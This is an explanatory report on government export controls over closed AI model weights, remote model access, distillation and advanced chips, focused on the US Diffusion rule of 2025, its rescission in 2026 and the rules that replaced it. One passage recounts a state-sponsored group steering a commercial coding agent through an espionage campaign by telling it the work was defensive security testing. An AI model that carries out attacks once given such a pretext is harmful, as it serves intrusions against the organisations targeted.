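# Government controls on spreading closed AI model weights and automated research capability

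## What governments are trying to control, and how an export control works

Export controls are laws that let a government decide which goods, software and technical knowledge may leave the country, and who may receive them. Most cover weapons, or machinery, materials and electronics that have both civilian and military uses. Since January 2025 the United States has tried several ways of extending them to the most capable AI models, and in October 2026 Chinese authorities proposed their own controls. Governments are trying to control both the trained model itself, which is a file, and the ability to have AI systems carry out research.

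### Weights, access and agents

A large AI model has an architecture, which is the plan of the calculation, and weights, which are the numbers used in that calculation. During training, computers adjust the weights repeatedly until the model's outputs fit the training data. For the largest models, this takes many thousands of specialised chips. Lawyers from the firm Sidley pointed out in Today's General Counsel's *Understanding New Export Controls on Advanced Computer Components and AI Model Weights* (2025) that a model's outputs are meaningless without the weights. It matters more to governments that anyone with the weights, the architecture and enough chips has the working model and needs nothing further from the company that trained it.

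The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download. With a closed-weight model, the developer keeps the weights, and customers use the model remotely on the provider's computers, through an app or through a programming interface (API) that takes requests from their own software. The provider can switch off this access within hours, but nobody can recall weights that have been published.

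Weights are hard to contain because the file is small for what it holds. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, or learned numbers, according to Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?* At one byte each, that comes to:

2.8 × 10¹² parameters × 1 byte = 2.8 × 10¹² bytes = 2.8 terabytes

A 2.8-terabyte file fits on one hard disk. Storing each weight in two bytes instead of one would double the file's size, and using half a byte, a common form of compression, would halve it. A connection of one gigabit per second would send the 2.8 terabytes abroad in a little over six hours. Copying the file leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice the theft.

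A research agent is a model joined to software that lets it act. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and waits, an agent takes a goal, breaks it into steps, writes and runs code, reads the results and decides what to try next, with little human direction. Woodward and Rogoyski describe an early case of such delegation in hacking. A Chinese state-sponsored group built a framework around one of Anthropic's commercial coding agents and used it to do an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work in an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations. The group did not need the model's weights because it could use the commercial product. Automated research capability, the ability to have research done by AI systems, can likewise come from holding a model or from buying access to one.

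### Five routes across a border

Research capability can reach a foreign user in five ways, and a different kind of control acts on each.

| Route | What the foreign user gets | Controls that act on it |
|---|---|---|
| The weights file | A permanent copy of the model | A control-list entry for weights; security rules for those who store them |
| Remote access | Use of the model for as long as the provider allows | A licence requirement for access; government review before release |
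| The model's answers | Results, and material for training an imitation | Limits on access; the provider's own terms and monitoring |
| The know-how of staff | Methods for building and running models | Deemed-export rules; secrecy and classification |
| Computing power | The means to train models or run them | Export licences for chips, including chips in foreign data centres |

The United States added model weights to its control list in January 2025 through the "Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion", usually called the Diffusion rule. The new entry, ECCN 4E091, covered only the weights of closed models trained with more than a set amount of compute, meaning the number of arithmetic operations used in training (Akin Gump, *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion*, 2025). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs controls on civilian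 technology with military uses, never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it on 19 November 2026 (BIS, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, 2026). That removed 4E091, and as of early December 2026 the American list has no entry for weights.

The law is least settled on remote access. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS told companies that letting a foreigner use software on a remote computer is not an export, as long as no technology or source code is transferred. In June 2026 the Commerce Department took the opposite position on two of Anthropic's models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

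A developer can copy part of a strong model's ability without obtaining its weights. In a process called distillation, the developer sends the model many questions, collects the answers, and trains a second model to produce similar ones. Distillation can't be detected from a single answer, so detecting it is mostly left to the provider, who can see the volume and pattern of requests.

Staff know things like how to prepare data and which training runs failed and why. The old rules on technical knowledge apply to what they know, within limits that the next part sets out.

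Governments have acted longest on computing power, since a stolen or downloaded model is useless without machines to run it. Nvidia's H200, a data-centre chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so it would take twenty of them just to hold Kimi K3's 2.8 terabytes. The United States has restricted advanced chips for China since October 2022. The rule of November 2026 adds a licence requirement for chips going to data centres, in any country, that supply large amounts of computing to companies with headquarters in China or certain other states, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The "remote access" in the titles of the rule and the alert means renting chips from a distance, not using somebody else's model. A Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia can train its own model on them, whereas one that buys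 access to an American model gets only what the provider serves.

### The steps of a US export control

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) authorises the President to regulate exports, mainly through the Commerce Department, according to GAO, the audit office of Congress. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Under *Part 732*, BIS's instructions for exporters, an exporter's duties depend on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it, and any other conduct that supports a weapons project.

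BIS can require an export licence only for items that are "subject to the EAR", and not all of those items need one. Under its *Part 734*, an item is subject to the EAR if it is in the United States or is of US origin, wherever it is now. Foreign goods are also covered if controlled American parts make up more than 25 per cent of their value (10 per cent for a few destinations), or if they are the direct product of certain American technology. Published information and software are excluded, so ordinary US export law does not reach open weights. The results of fundamental research are also excluded, which limits the government's ability to control know-how.

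The term "export" is broad and includes sending a file abroad. A reexport is a shipment from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer is a change of user or use within one foreign country. A deemed export occurs when someone releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States. BIS treats this as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A conversation or a look at a screen can count as a release, so an American laboratory may need a licence before one of its own engineers who is a foreign national can see certain work.

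Next the exporter looks up the item on the Commerce Control List. Each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), such as 3A090 for advanced chips. In 4E091, the former number for weights, the 4 stood for computers and the E for technology. Exporters classify their own goods and are responsible for mistakes, but they can ask BIS for a classification, and BIS commits to answering within 14 days. Any item that is subject to the EAR but not on the list is classified as EAR99. BIS can also place a new technology in a temporary series while it decides what to do, and Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use this series to publish a general threshold for AI models.

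The entry gives the reasons for control, such as national security. The exporter looks these up in the Country Chart, a table of countries and reasons for control, where an X means the shipment needs a licence. For advanced chips, the most important country group is D:5, which contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China.

A separate check then covers who will use the item and for what purpose, even if the item is unlisted. BIS keeps lists of people and firms that exporters may not deal with, and it forbids exports for certain uses, including foreign military intelligence. It can also send a company an "is-informed" letter, which requires a licence for particular exports that the published rules would have allowed. BIS may send one where it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military-intelligence user. Commerce has sent these letters fairly regularly for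 chips and chip-making equipment bound for China, often before issuing a public rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). The June 2026 order to Anthropic took the same form, but was broader than any earlier letter.

If a licence is necessary, the exporter may still qualify for a licence exception, a standing permission for certain goods, destinations or users. Exceptions seldom help against the bans on particular users and uses. If no exception applies, the exporter applies for a licence, and BIS and other agencies judge the application under a review policy. Officials refuse applications under a presumption of denial unless the applicant can show good reason for approval, whereas case-by-case review starts without that presumption. The review policy can matter as much as the licence requirement itself. BIS's *Revision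 to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the H200 and similar chips for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, so exporters still had to apply but had a much better chance of approval.

Violators face up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million per violation, according to BIS's *Penalties*. Without going to a criminal court, BIS can impose fines of up to $374,474 per violation (the figure set in January 2025) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. In February 2026, Applied Materials, which makes chip-production equipment, and its Korean subsidiary agreed to pay about $252 million over exports to China, which reflected the maximum of twice the transaction value, Mondaq (2026) reported. BIS can also bar a violator from participating in US export trade, which would probably cost an AI company with customers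 all over the world more than the fine.

### Why research automation is a special case

A research agent is more like a machine tool than a controlled chip or missile part, because the buyer can use it to keep making things. Governments have long controlled precise machine tools for that reason. But a research agent produces more technology, in the form of designs, code and methods, and some of that technology may improve the next generation of AI models. The seller cannot list in advance what the buyer will obtain.

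This fits poorly with the legal definitions. ECRA defines "technology" as information necessary for the development, production or use of some other item, and the EAR refer to information "required" for it. Mayer Brown notes that Commerce's June 2026 letter did not identify the items for which Anthropic's models were necessary. Better drafting alone would not close this gap, because a general research agent may help with thousands of controlled items and be strictly necessary for none of them. Officials must therefore either stretch the definition or write a control for agents themselves.

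There is also no obvious technical line between harmless and dangerous research agents. Regulators can separate an ordinary lathe from one fit for missile parts by its precision. But an agent that can search for a drug by reading the literature, proposing molecules and planning tests can use the same skills to search for a poison, and an agent that writes software for a hospital can write the training code for a rival AI model. In its November 2026 rule, BIS exempted one civilian use of computing power, the commercial recommender systems that shops and social networks use to choose what to show people. That exemption works because the use is narrow and easy to recognise, which research is not.

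Controls on end use therefore depend on someone monitoring how the model is used. A provider of remote access can see requests and cut a customer off, which the seller of a weights file cannot do. But monitoring can fail when users disguise their purpose. In the espionage campaign that Woodward and Rogoyski describe, the operators got the agent to cooperate by telling it that the work was defensive security testing.

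### Timeline, January 2025 to December 2026

- **13 January 2025:** BIS issues the Diffusion rule, the first US export control on AI model weights.
- **13 May 2025:** The Commerce Department announces that it will not enforce the rule and plans to rescind it, as recorded in GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026).
- **2 June 2026:** The White House releases an executive order creating a voluntary process for AI developers and the government to work together on the release of frontier models.
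- **12 June 2026:** Commerce sends Anthropic an is-informed letter requiring a licence before any foreign person may use its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic disables both for all users.
- **26 June 2026:** A second letter exempts certain trusted partners, and Anthropic's own foreign employees, from the requirement for Mythos 5.
- **1 July 2026:** Access to both models resumes.
- **16 October 2026:** Chinese authorities publish Announcement No. 48, proposing export controls on large-model weights, agents and other technologies.
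- **19 November 2026:** BIS formally rescinds the Diffusion rule, removes ECCN 4E091 and adds the licence requirement for chips in data centres that serve companies from China and certain other countries.

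## How the January 2025 US rule controlled closed model weights

The Diffusion rule fills 41 pages of the Federal Register, the US government's official journal (volume 90, starting at page 4544), and most of them concern chips. The control on weights consists of one entry on the Commerce Control List, a worldwide licence requirement, an exception for companies from the United States and 18 close allies, and a few supporting provisions. BIS gave exporters until 15 May 2025 to comply but never enforced the rule.

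### Why BIS chose the weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains in its preamble why officials chose to control model weights. Outsiders can often find a model's architecture and supporting code in public documents, or reverse engineer them, but producing a leading model's weights requires running thousands of advanced chips for several months. Anyone who holds the weights can also remove the developer's safeguards more easily than a customer who only has an app. A terrorist group that obtained the weights through a single leak might keep the model's full range of abilities permanently.

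The officials took their list of dangers from 2024 intelligence and homeland security assessments: military and intelligence uses, help for non-experts who want to build chemical or biological weapons, powerful cyberattacks, and mass surveillance. They weighed these dangers against the drawbacks of keeping models in the United States. Foreign companies might find uses that American ones would miss, and American developers might need to store models abroad to serve foreign customers well. When it announced the rule, BIS added that the full benefits of AI could not be achieved without the active participation of allies and partners.

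BIS therefore regulated where the weights could be stored but did not restrict remote use. It expected strong models to spread eventually, but wanted to slow that spread so that officials and developers could study each generation of models and work on safeguards before its weights were available worldwide.

### What ECCN 4E091 covered

The entry applied to the "parameters" of any AI model trained with 10²⁶ or more "operations". Parameters meant every value a model learns in training. Operations meant the arithmetic of the main training run and of any later training, such as fine-tuning (training a finished model further for a particular purpose). Collecting and cleaning the data did not count.

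BIS included a worked example of the count, for a very simple network with N parameters. To turn one piece of data into an output, the network multiplies and adds once for each parameter, which makes 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes twice as many, 4N. Each piece of data therefore costs 6N operations, and a data set of D pieces costs 6ND. Developers use the same estimate for language models, where D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data. In many large models only some of the parameters work on any given token, and N is then the number of active ones:

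compute = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Take a larger model with 500 billion active parameters and 40 trillion training tokens, and a smaller one with 200 billion and 30 trillion:

larger model: 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶

smaller model: 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵

The larger model is above the threshold and the smaller one is well below it. BIS chose this threshold because weaker models were already stored around the world and available from foreign sources, so controlling them would have achieved nothing. Government experts also expected the next generation of models, trained with about 10²⁶ operations, to make dangerous activities significantly easier.

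A developer might try to get under the line by distilling a large model into a small one. BIS anticipated this. If more than ten per cent of the training operations used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer had to add the operations spent on generating that data. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the operations spent on training it counted too. Suppose the smaller model took a fifth of its tokens, 6 × 10¹², from unpublished text that the larger model had written. Writing a token costs about 2N operations, so the total becomes:

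(3.6 × 10²⁵) + (2 × 5 × 10¹¹ × 6 × 10¹²) + (1.2 × 10²⁶) = 1.62 × 10²⁶

The smaller model now exceeds the threshold too. This works for a company that distils its own models and knows how much compute they used. A foreign imitator that has collected answers from another company's model usually doesn't know how much compute went into that model, and has little reason to report the total honestly.

The entry did not apply to published weights, however much compute was used to train them. If a company trained a published model further in private, its version was controlled only if the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25 per cent of a moving benchmark described below, whichever was higher. (The preamble gives 2 × 10²⁵, but the control text would have bound exporters.) A company that fine-tuned a closed model got no such allowance, because the new operations were added to the original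 total.

To set the benchmark, officials would identify the open-weight model with the best overall results on widely used tests, then estimate how many operations a developer would need to match it using the most efficient published methods. Any closed model trained with fewer operations than that was exempt from the control. If the estimate were 1.5 × 10²⁶, for example, the larger model above would be exempt. Exporters could make the comparison themselves, relying on guidance from BIS or on technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, or ask BIS for a ruling.

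In the preamble, BIS described the test as exempting closed models that were "less powerful" than the best open one, but the entry compared the number of operations used in training. An inefficiently trained closed model could therefore need a licence even if it performed worse than an open model, while an efficiently trained one could be exempt even if it outperformed every open model.

The control entry contained no procedure for resetting the 10²⁶ threshold. To lower it, BIS would have had to amend the regulation, although under ECRA it could have done that without asking for comments first. Only the comparison with open models could move, and only upwards, because BIS specified that the estimate used in it should not fall as training methods improved. Some summaries give the impression that BIS could raise and lower the threshold itself. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an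 entry in a database of AI laws, describes the threshold as adjustable, and Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes the control as applying "initially" at 10²⁶.

### From the licence requirement to a decision

The owner of a controlled model needed a licence to send its weights to any other country, including Canada and Britain. Foreign holders also needed a licence to transfer the weights to a third country or to a new user in their own country.

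Many companies could have avoided applying for a licence by using License Exception AIA (Artificial Intelligence Authorization), the only exception available for weights. It covered recipients if they and their ultimate parent companies were headquartered in the United States or one of 18 other places: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Poland and Portugal, both NATO members, were not on the list. Headquarters mattered more than the location of the computers, so a Japanese company could store weights in Brazil under the exception, but a Brazilian company could not use it even for a data centre in Japan. Nobody could use it to send weights to Macau or to the arms-embargoed countries in group D:5, which include China.

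Companies from outside the listed countries had to apply, and BIS would have judged their applications under a presumption of denial. One passage of the preamble applied that presumption to every application for weights, but the regulation itself applied it only to end users whose headquarters or ultimate parent was outside the listed countries.

The exception set security conditions for the building where the weights would be stored. As written, the regulation applied these conditions in allied countries too. The data centre had to meet a standard equivalent to FedRAMP High, the US government's most demanding level for unclassified cloud services, and an accredited outside assessor had to confirm this every year. The server rooms could not have windows. The operator needed either guards on patrol around the clock or an intrusion alarm that brought a response within 15 minutes. It also had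 to vet staff and deny unescorted access to anyone who had worked for the government, armed forces or intelligence services of China or another D:5 country.

Other conditions dealt with theft over a network. The weights had to sit on machines that no other organisation used. The operator had to work out how much data each connection to them really needed to carry, and then cap it at that rate. If somebody could copy out the weights within six months at the permitted rate, the operator could offer access only through a narrow, carefully reviewed interface. For a 2.8-terabyte file, the size of Kimi K3 at one byte per weight, the critical rate is:

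(2.8 × 10¹² bytes) ÷ (1.58 × 10⁷ seconds) ≈ 1.8 × 10⁵ bytes per second

That is about 180 kilobytes per second, which a home internet connection easily exceeds, so almost any useful connection to the weights would have needed the stricter treatment. Companies had a year to prepare for these conditions, compared with 120 days for the rest of the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The bureau set no comparable general standard for developers who kept their weights inside the United States, although a thief could equally target weights stored there.

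BIS also claimed authority over some models that had never been in the United States, through a new foreign direct product rule. Such rules extend American export law to things that foreigners make with American technology. BIS treated a data centre as a factory, its controlled chips as major components of the factory, and the weights as the product. A German company that trained a model in Germany with 10²⁶ operations on controlled Nvidia chips would have needed an American licence to give the weights to a Brazilian company, but could have used the exception to give them to a Japanese one. The rule would still have applied if the company had trained the model further on uncontrolled hardware. BIS judged that nobody could reach 10²⁶ operations without advanced chips, and found that many foreign developers relied on American technology for theirs. The rule would not have reached a developer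 that had enough chips made without American technology.

A foreign firm can also rent American cloud computers, train a model on them and take delivery of the weights. If the customer is an American subsidiary of an Indian company, the export happens when the subsidiary sends the weights to its parent, not when the cloud provider delivers them inside the United States. BIS added such cases to its "red flags", the published warning signs that oblige an exporter to ask questions. A provider helping to train a controlled model for a company from outside the listed countries had to ask whether the customer meant to export the model. If so, the provider had to apply for a licence or tell the customer that one was needed. A provider that ignored the red flag risked liability for aiding a violation.

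The rule's chip quotas supported its control on weights by making it harder for other countries to train equivalent models. BIS measured chips by "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works on. Companies from the 18 allies could buy advanced chips almost freely. Most other countries were each allocated 790 million units for 2025 to 2027, or roughly 50,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips, and a single buyer could import about 1,700 of these chips a year without a licence. Data-centre companies that passed a security review received separate and much larger allowances. BIS set these about 12 months behind the size of the computing clusters it expected the most advanced models to need. American companies with the broadest authorisation had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States.

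### The larger model in four cases

Suppose that an American developer owns the larger model, at 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, and that no published model comes close to it.

The developer first copies the weights to a data centre in Japan. This is an export and normally needs a licence, but the exception lets the developer proceed without applying for one if the operator is a Japanese or American company and the building meets the security conditions. An existing data centre may need expensive changes to meet those conditions, and the outside assessor has to approve them.

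If the developer chooses India instead, the result depends on who runs the data centre. An American cloud company with a compliant data centre in Mumbai can receive the weights under the exception, just as it could in Japan. An Indian company needs a licence, and its application faces a presumption of denial even if its security is better. BIS was relying on the legal and commercial pressure it could put on companies from listed countries, which is a reasonable but indirect basis for trust.

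If the developer showed the weights to a foreign engineer in its California office, this would ordinarily be a deemed export. But BIS exempted "permanent regular employees" of any nationality at companies from the United States and the 18 allies. A Chinese citizen on the developer's permanent staff could therefore work on the weights without a licence under 4E091, while an Indian citizen visiting from an Indian company would need one. American laboratories employ many foreign researchers, and the exemption meant they did not have to apply for a licence for each one. It also left a way for weights and know-how to leak, which the rest of the rule did little to prevent.

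Finally, the weights control did not apply if the developer kept the weights in Virginia and sold access over the internet to a customer in Shanghai. BIS stated in the preamble that it was imposing no new restrictions on apps and APIs, and it presented continued remote access as an advantage of controlling where weights are located. This left a very large gap in the control of automated research capability, because a customer who never held the model could still use it to write code, analyse experiments and plan research while the account stayed open, within any limits the developer set.

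None of these steps would have needed a licence under 4E091 for the smaller model. Only the general bans on particular users and uses would have applied.

### Training compute as a measure of capability

BIS called training compute a "reasonable proxy" for a model's performance, since research had shown that models generally improve with more compute, data and parameters. Developers also fix a compute budget before training, so they know in advance whether a model will need a licence. A test of dangerous abilities would have measured BIS's concern more directly, but officials and companies could dispute the results, and a company would get them only after paying for training. BIS promised to consider better measures as they appeared.

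However, the evidence behind the proxy holds for a fixed architecture, and developers keep changing their architectures and methods. BIS knew this, since it partly attributed the lead of closed models over open ones to secret techniques for getting more ability out of the same compute. Suppose one such technique halves the operations needed to train the larger model, from 1.2 × 10²⁶ to 6 × 10²⁵. The new model can do everything the old one could, but it is below the threshold, so its owner can export it without a 4E091 licence. As methods improve, a fixed threshold therefore covers fewer of the models at any given level of ability.

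The count also excludes computation after training ends. A user can often get better work from a finished model by letting it reason for longer, giving it better software tools, or running many copies on different parts of a problem. This especially matters for research agents, whose output depends on surrounding software and the computing power available to run them. 4E091 treated buyers with the same weights alike, even though their research capability could be very different.

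The rule could also miss dangerous specialised models. To justify the control, BIS gave the example of a model trained on data about chemical compounds or biological sequences, which could help someone develop weapons. Such a model can be far smaller than a general language model, and the rule would not have covered it if its training took less than 10²⁶ operations.

The threshold was defensible as a rough filter for the largest general models of early 2025, because it was easy to apply and did not affect most of the industry. It was much less suitable as a lasting definition of dangerous capability, and it would have needed regular revision. China's draft controls of October 2026 used the same figure and so had the same problem.

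### The exemption for published weights

Under the rule, a developer who wanted to send a controlled model to one Indian company would probably have been refused a licence. The same developer could, without a licence, put the file on a public website where anyone could download it, including the Indian company and the Chinese armed forces. BIS stated in its conditions for approved data centres that they did not prevent the intentional publication of weights, data or code. The incentive to publish extended to training data, because published data did not count towards the distillation total, even if a controlled model had generated it.

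The drafters did not discuss this incentive. They defended the exemption partly by saying that it followed BIS's general practice of not controlling published technology. They also judged that the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks for the time being. Small research groups could study the safety of open models and develop defences against cyber attacks, small companies could build specialised products such as translation applications, and governments could examine the risks for themselves. In January 2025 the drafters knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and they considered the best open models weaker than the best closed ones. They committed to monitoring the risks.

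Few developers that depend on selling access to a closed model would publish its weights just to avoid some paperwork, because they would be giving away their main asset. The incentive to publish is stronger for a company that earns its money elsewhere, or that has fallen behind and wants users more than revenue. BIS had no means of stopping either kind of company from publishing.

*The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, argues that the exemptions mattered more than the threshold and made the rule largely symbolic. That criticism was overstated when BIS wrote the rule. If every known model above the threshold was closed, the exemption for published weights applied to none of them, and the rule covered the models that worried its drafters most. The criticism is much stronger over a longer period. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA),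 another Commerce Department agency, had observed in its July 2024 report on open weights that closed models were good indicators of what open models might later do. On that view, a control on closed weights protects a given level of capability only until an open model catches up.

The rule set this time limit by comparing closed models with the best open model. Each stronger open release could free more closed models from the licence requirement, whether the publisher was American or Chinese. BIS accepted this, reasoning that nobody would bother to steal a closed model when a better one was free to download. American officials have apparently kept the distinction between open and closed models since then. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* reports that the voluntary review framework the White House completed in 2026 also leaves out open-weight models.

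## Why the rule was withdrawn and what replaced it

The Commerce Department abandoned the whole Diffusion rule two days before exporters had to comply with it, but took another 18 months to remove it from the regulations. The replacement covers chips and chip rentals but not model weights.

### Two steps, 18 months apart

The department announced its decision on 13 May 2025 in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). Despite its title, this press release did not change the regulations. BIS promised a replacement rule and a regulation to formalise the rescission, but gave no date for either. The only immediate change was that Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary in charge of BIS, told enforcement officials not to apply the rule. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule* more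 carefully describes a rescission that BIS had "initiated".

BIS completed the rescission on 19 November 2026 by publishing an interim final rule in the Federal Register (vol. 91, p. 74970). A rule of this type takes effect at once, and the agency collects comments afterwards, in this case until 19 January 2027. Between the order not to enforce ECCN 4E091 and its rescission, the control remained in the regulations. Articles from that period that call it repealed are premature, and those that treat it as a working restriction are misleading.

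The few companies that owned such models could send weights abroad without expecting a penalty, but the legal basis for this was weak, because Kessler or a successor could have reversed the instruction without writing a new rule. The companies also did not know what the promised replacement would require, which made it harder to plan data centres abroad.

Chip sellers had more trouble because the Diffusion rule had added new controls and also rewritten older ones, moving some licence requirements from one part of the regulations to another. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that compliance staff began to wonder whether BIS had suspended the older requirements along with the new ones. Since November 2023, sellers had needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company with a Chinese parent, wherever the buyer was. After May 2025, some apparently assumed they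 no longer needed one for Chinese-owned subsidiaries in places like Singapore and Malaysia.

On 29 May 2026, an anonymous memo began circulating in Washington, alleging that Chinese companies were now free to buy the most advanced chips. Two days later, BIS issued guidance saying that the 2023 requirement had applied all along. Officials disagreed over the following week about whether their own policy had created the gap. If BIS was right, companies that had relied on the gap could face penalties for past sales.

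In the November 2026 rule, BIS deleted everything specific to weights. *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026), from an investment newsletter, lists five deletions: the control entry, the definition of "model weights", the claim over models trained abroad on American chips, the red flag for cloud providers, and the exception for companies from the United States and 18 allies. BIS also deleted the national chip quotas.

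Morrison Foerster point out that BIS kept two parts of the Diffusion rule, neither of which concerns weights, though Gayed describes the entire rule as repealed. The first part, License Exception ACM, helps companies move advanced chips between countries during manufacturing. The second is the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for chips, which can cover a chip made in Taiwan whatever its destination.

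### The objections were mostly about chips

In its May 2025 announcement, BIS argued that the Diffusion rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with paperwork, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Each complaint had some merit. A cloud company with data centres in several regions would have had to track national quotas, get its sites approved, and limit how much of its computing power it placed abroad. The governments of Poland and Portugal could reasonably ask why their companies deserved less trust than Japanese ones.

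Critics also feared that American companies would lose customers. Gayed argues that the quotas drove allied governments to negotiate with hardware suppliers from other countries instead of accepting American rationing. The version of this argument that matters most to American policy concerns Chinese suppliers.

All of this applies much better to the chip quotas than to the weights control. The quotas would have affected chip makers, server makers, cloud companies and most of the world's governments, while the weights control would have affected a handful of developers, and only when they wanted to place a model abroad, since they could still sell remote access without a licence. BIS did not mention weights in its May 2025 announcement, so it gave no specific reason for dropping that control. Gayed objects to the weights control as an attempt to police numbers on servers around the world,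 but the harm he describes is to hardware sales.

BIS could have met most of the objections and still kept 4E091, the control on weights, by deleting the quotas and adding the remaining NATO members to the list of allies. The main argument for doing so is that a closed model's weights are worth protecting even if chips are not scarce, because nobody can recall a copy. The argument for also keeping the quotas depends on American bargaining power. If buyers have no good alternative to American chips, the United States can demand tighter security in return for them, but only until the chips are delivered.

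The weights control seems to have been withdrawn mainly because it was part of an unpopular rule about chips. It also had serious weaknesses of its own, especially its fixed compute threshold and its exemption for published weights. These would have been good reasons to revise or even abolish it, but BIS did not cite them.

### Promoting exports instead of rationing them

When he ended enforcement, Kessler promised to share American AI with trusted countries while keeping it from adversaries. President Trump acted on the promise to share it on 23 July 2025, in the executive order *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*. The order told the Commerce Department to set up an American AI Exports Program within 90 days and invite groups of companies to propose complete packages for particular countries. A package includes chips and servers, cloud services, data systems, AI models,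 security measures, and applications for fields such as health care and farming. The government can support the packages it selects with loans, loan guarantees and diplomatic help.

Companies in the programme must still obey export controls, but a package could well include a leading closed model installed in a foreign data centre, which BIS had tried to restrict six months earlier.

The programme's rationale is market share. Governments and companies worldwide will buy AI systems from someone, and their first choice tends to last because engineers learn one supplier's software and build later systems to fit it. If American companies sell first, other countries will depend on them, and Washington will keep some power over how those countries use the technology. If the United States holds back, Chinese suppliers will gain the customers, the revenue to improve their products, and influence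 over technical standards.

The argument's weakness in 2025 was the short supply of Chinese chips. Kessler himself told a House committee in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, and that most or all of them would go to customers in China. By number, that was only about what four middle-tier countries together could have bought under their three-year quotas. A country that couldn't get American chips would have struggled to find Chinese ones, at least for a while. The argument is stronger over five or ten years, as Chinese production grows.

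Unlike chips, models can be copied without a factory. A ministry or bank that insists on running a model on its own premises, and can't obtain the weights of an American one, can download a Chinese open-weight model the same day. Under the market-share argument, a control on weights would therefore lose customers to Chinese suppliers faster than a control on chips would, although it would affect fewer customers.

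Results so far say more about chip sales than about the programme. When the 90 days ran out in October 2025, the department launched the programme by asking companies how it should work. The big sales came through individual licences. In November 2025 Commerce authorised G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia to buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each. Even if each chip counts for only 36,000 units of total processing performance, the figure for an older Nvidia chip called the B200, each company's allowance comes to:

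35,000 chips × 36,000 units = 1.26 billion units

That is more than the basic three-year quota the Diffusion rule set for most countries. So the government had replaced general quotas with large deals for chosen buyers. In January 2026 it also made it easier to sell the H200 to China.

Nvidia's revenue rose about 65 per cent to $215.94 billion in its 2026 financial year, according to Gayed. Demand was strong, but the total is weak evidence about export policy because American cloud companies were among the largest buyers. A test of the market-share argument would have to identify foreign customers who bought American systems but would otherwise have bought Chinese ones, and sales totals don't include that information.

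### Licences for data centres that serve Chinese companies

The November 2026 rule dealt with a gap that had existed since the first chip controls. A seller needed a licence to ship advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia, but a Malaysian data centre could buy the same chips and rent them to that subsidiary. BIS's advisory opinions of 2009 and 2014 had left such rentals outside the EAR, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

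In May 2025, BIS had only partly closed the gap. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) lists a policy statement on chips used to train AI models among the guidance issued with the announcement. In the statement, BIS warned that training a model for a Chinese company could require a licence if the purpose was military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The statement did not cover ordinary commercial training.

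Officials at the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the new rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super Intelligence" is the term a recent executive order told agencies to use for AI.) Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said he had never seen another agency write a BIS rule.

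An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the exporter knows that the centre will provide more than 12 million units of total processing performance to companies from China, Macau or another D:5 country. As in the Diffusion rule, a company's nationality depends on where it or its parent is headquartered, so a Singapore subsidiary of a Shanghai company counts as Chinese. BIS reviews applications case by case.

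Nvidia's H200 counts for about 15,800 units, and the newer B200 for about 36,000, so the threshold corresponds to:

H200: 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

B200: 12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 333 chips

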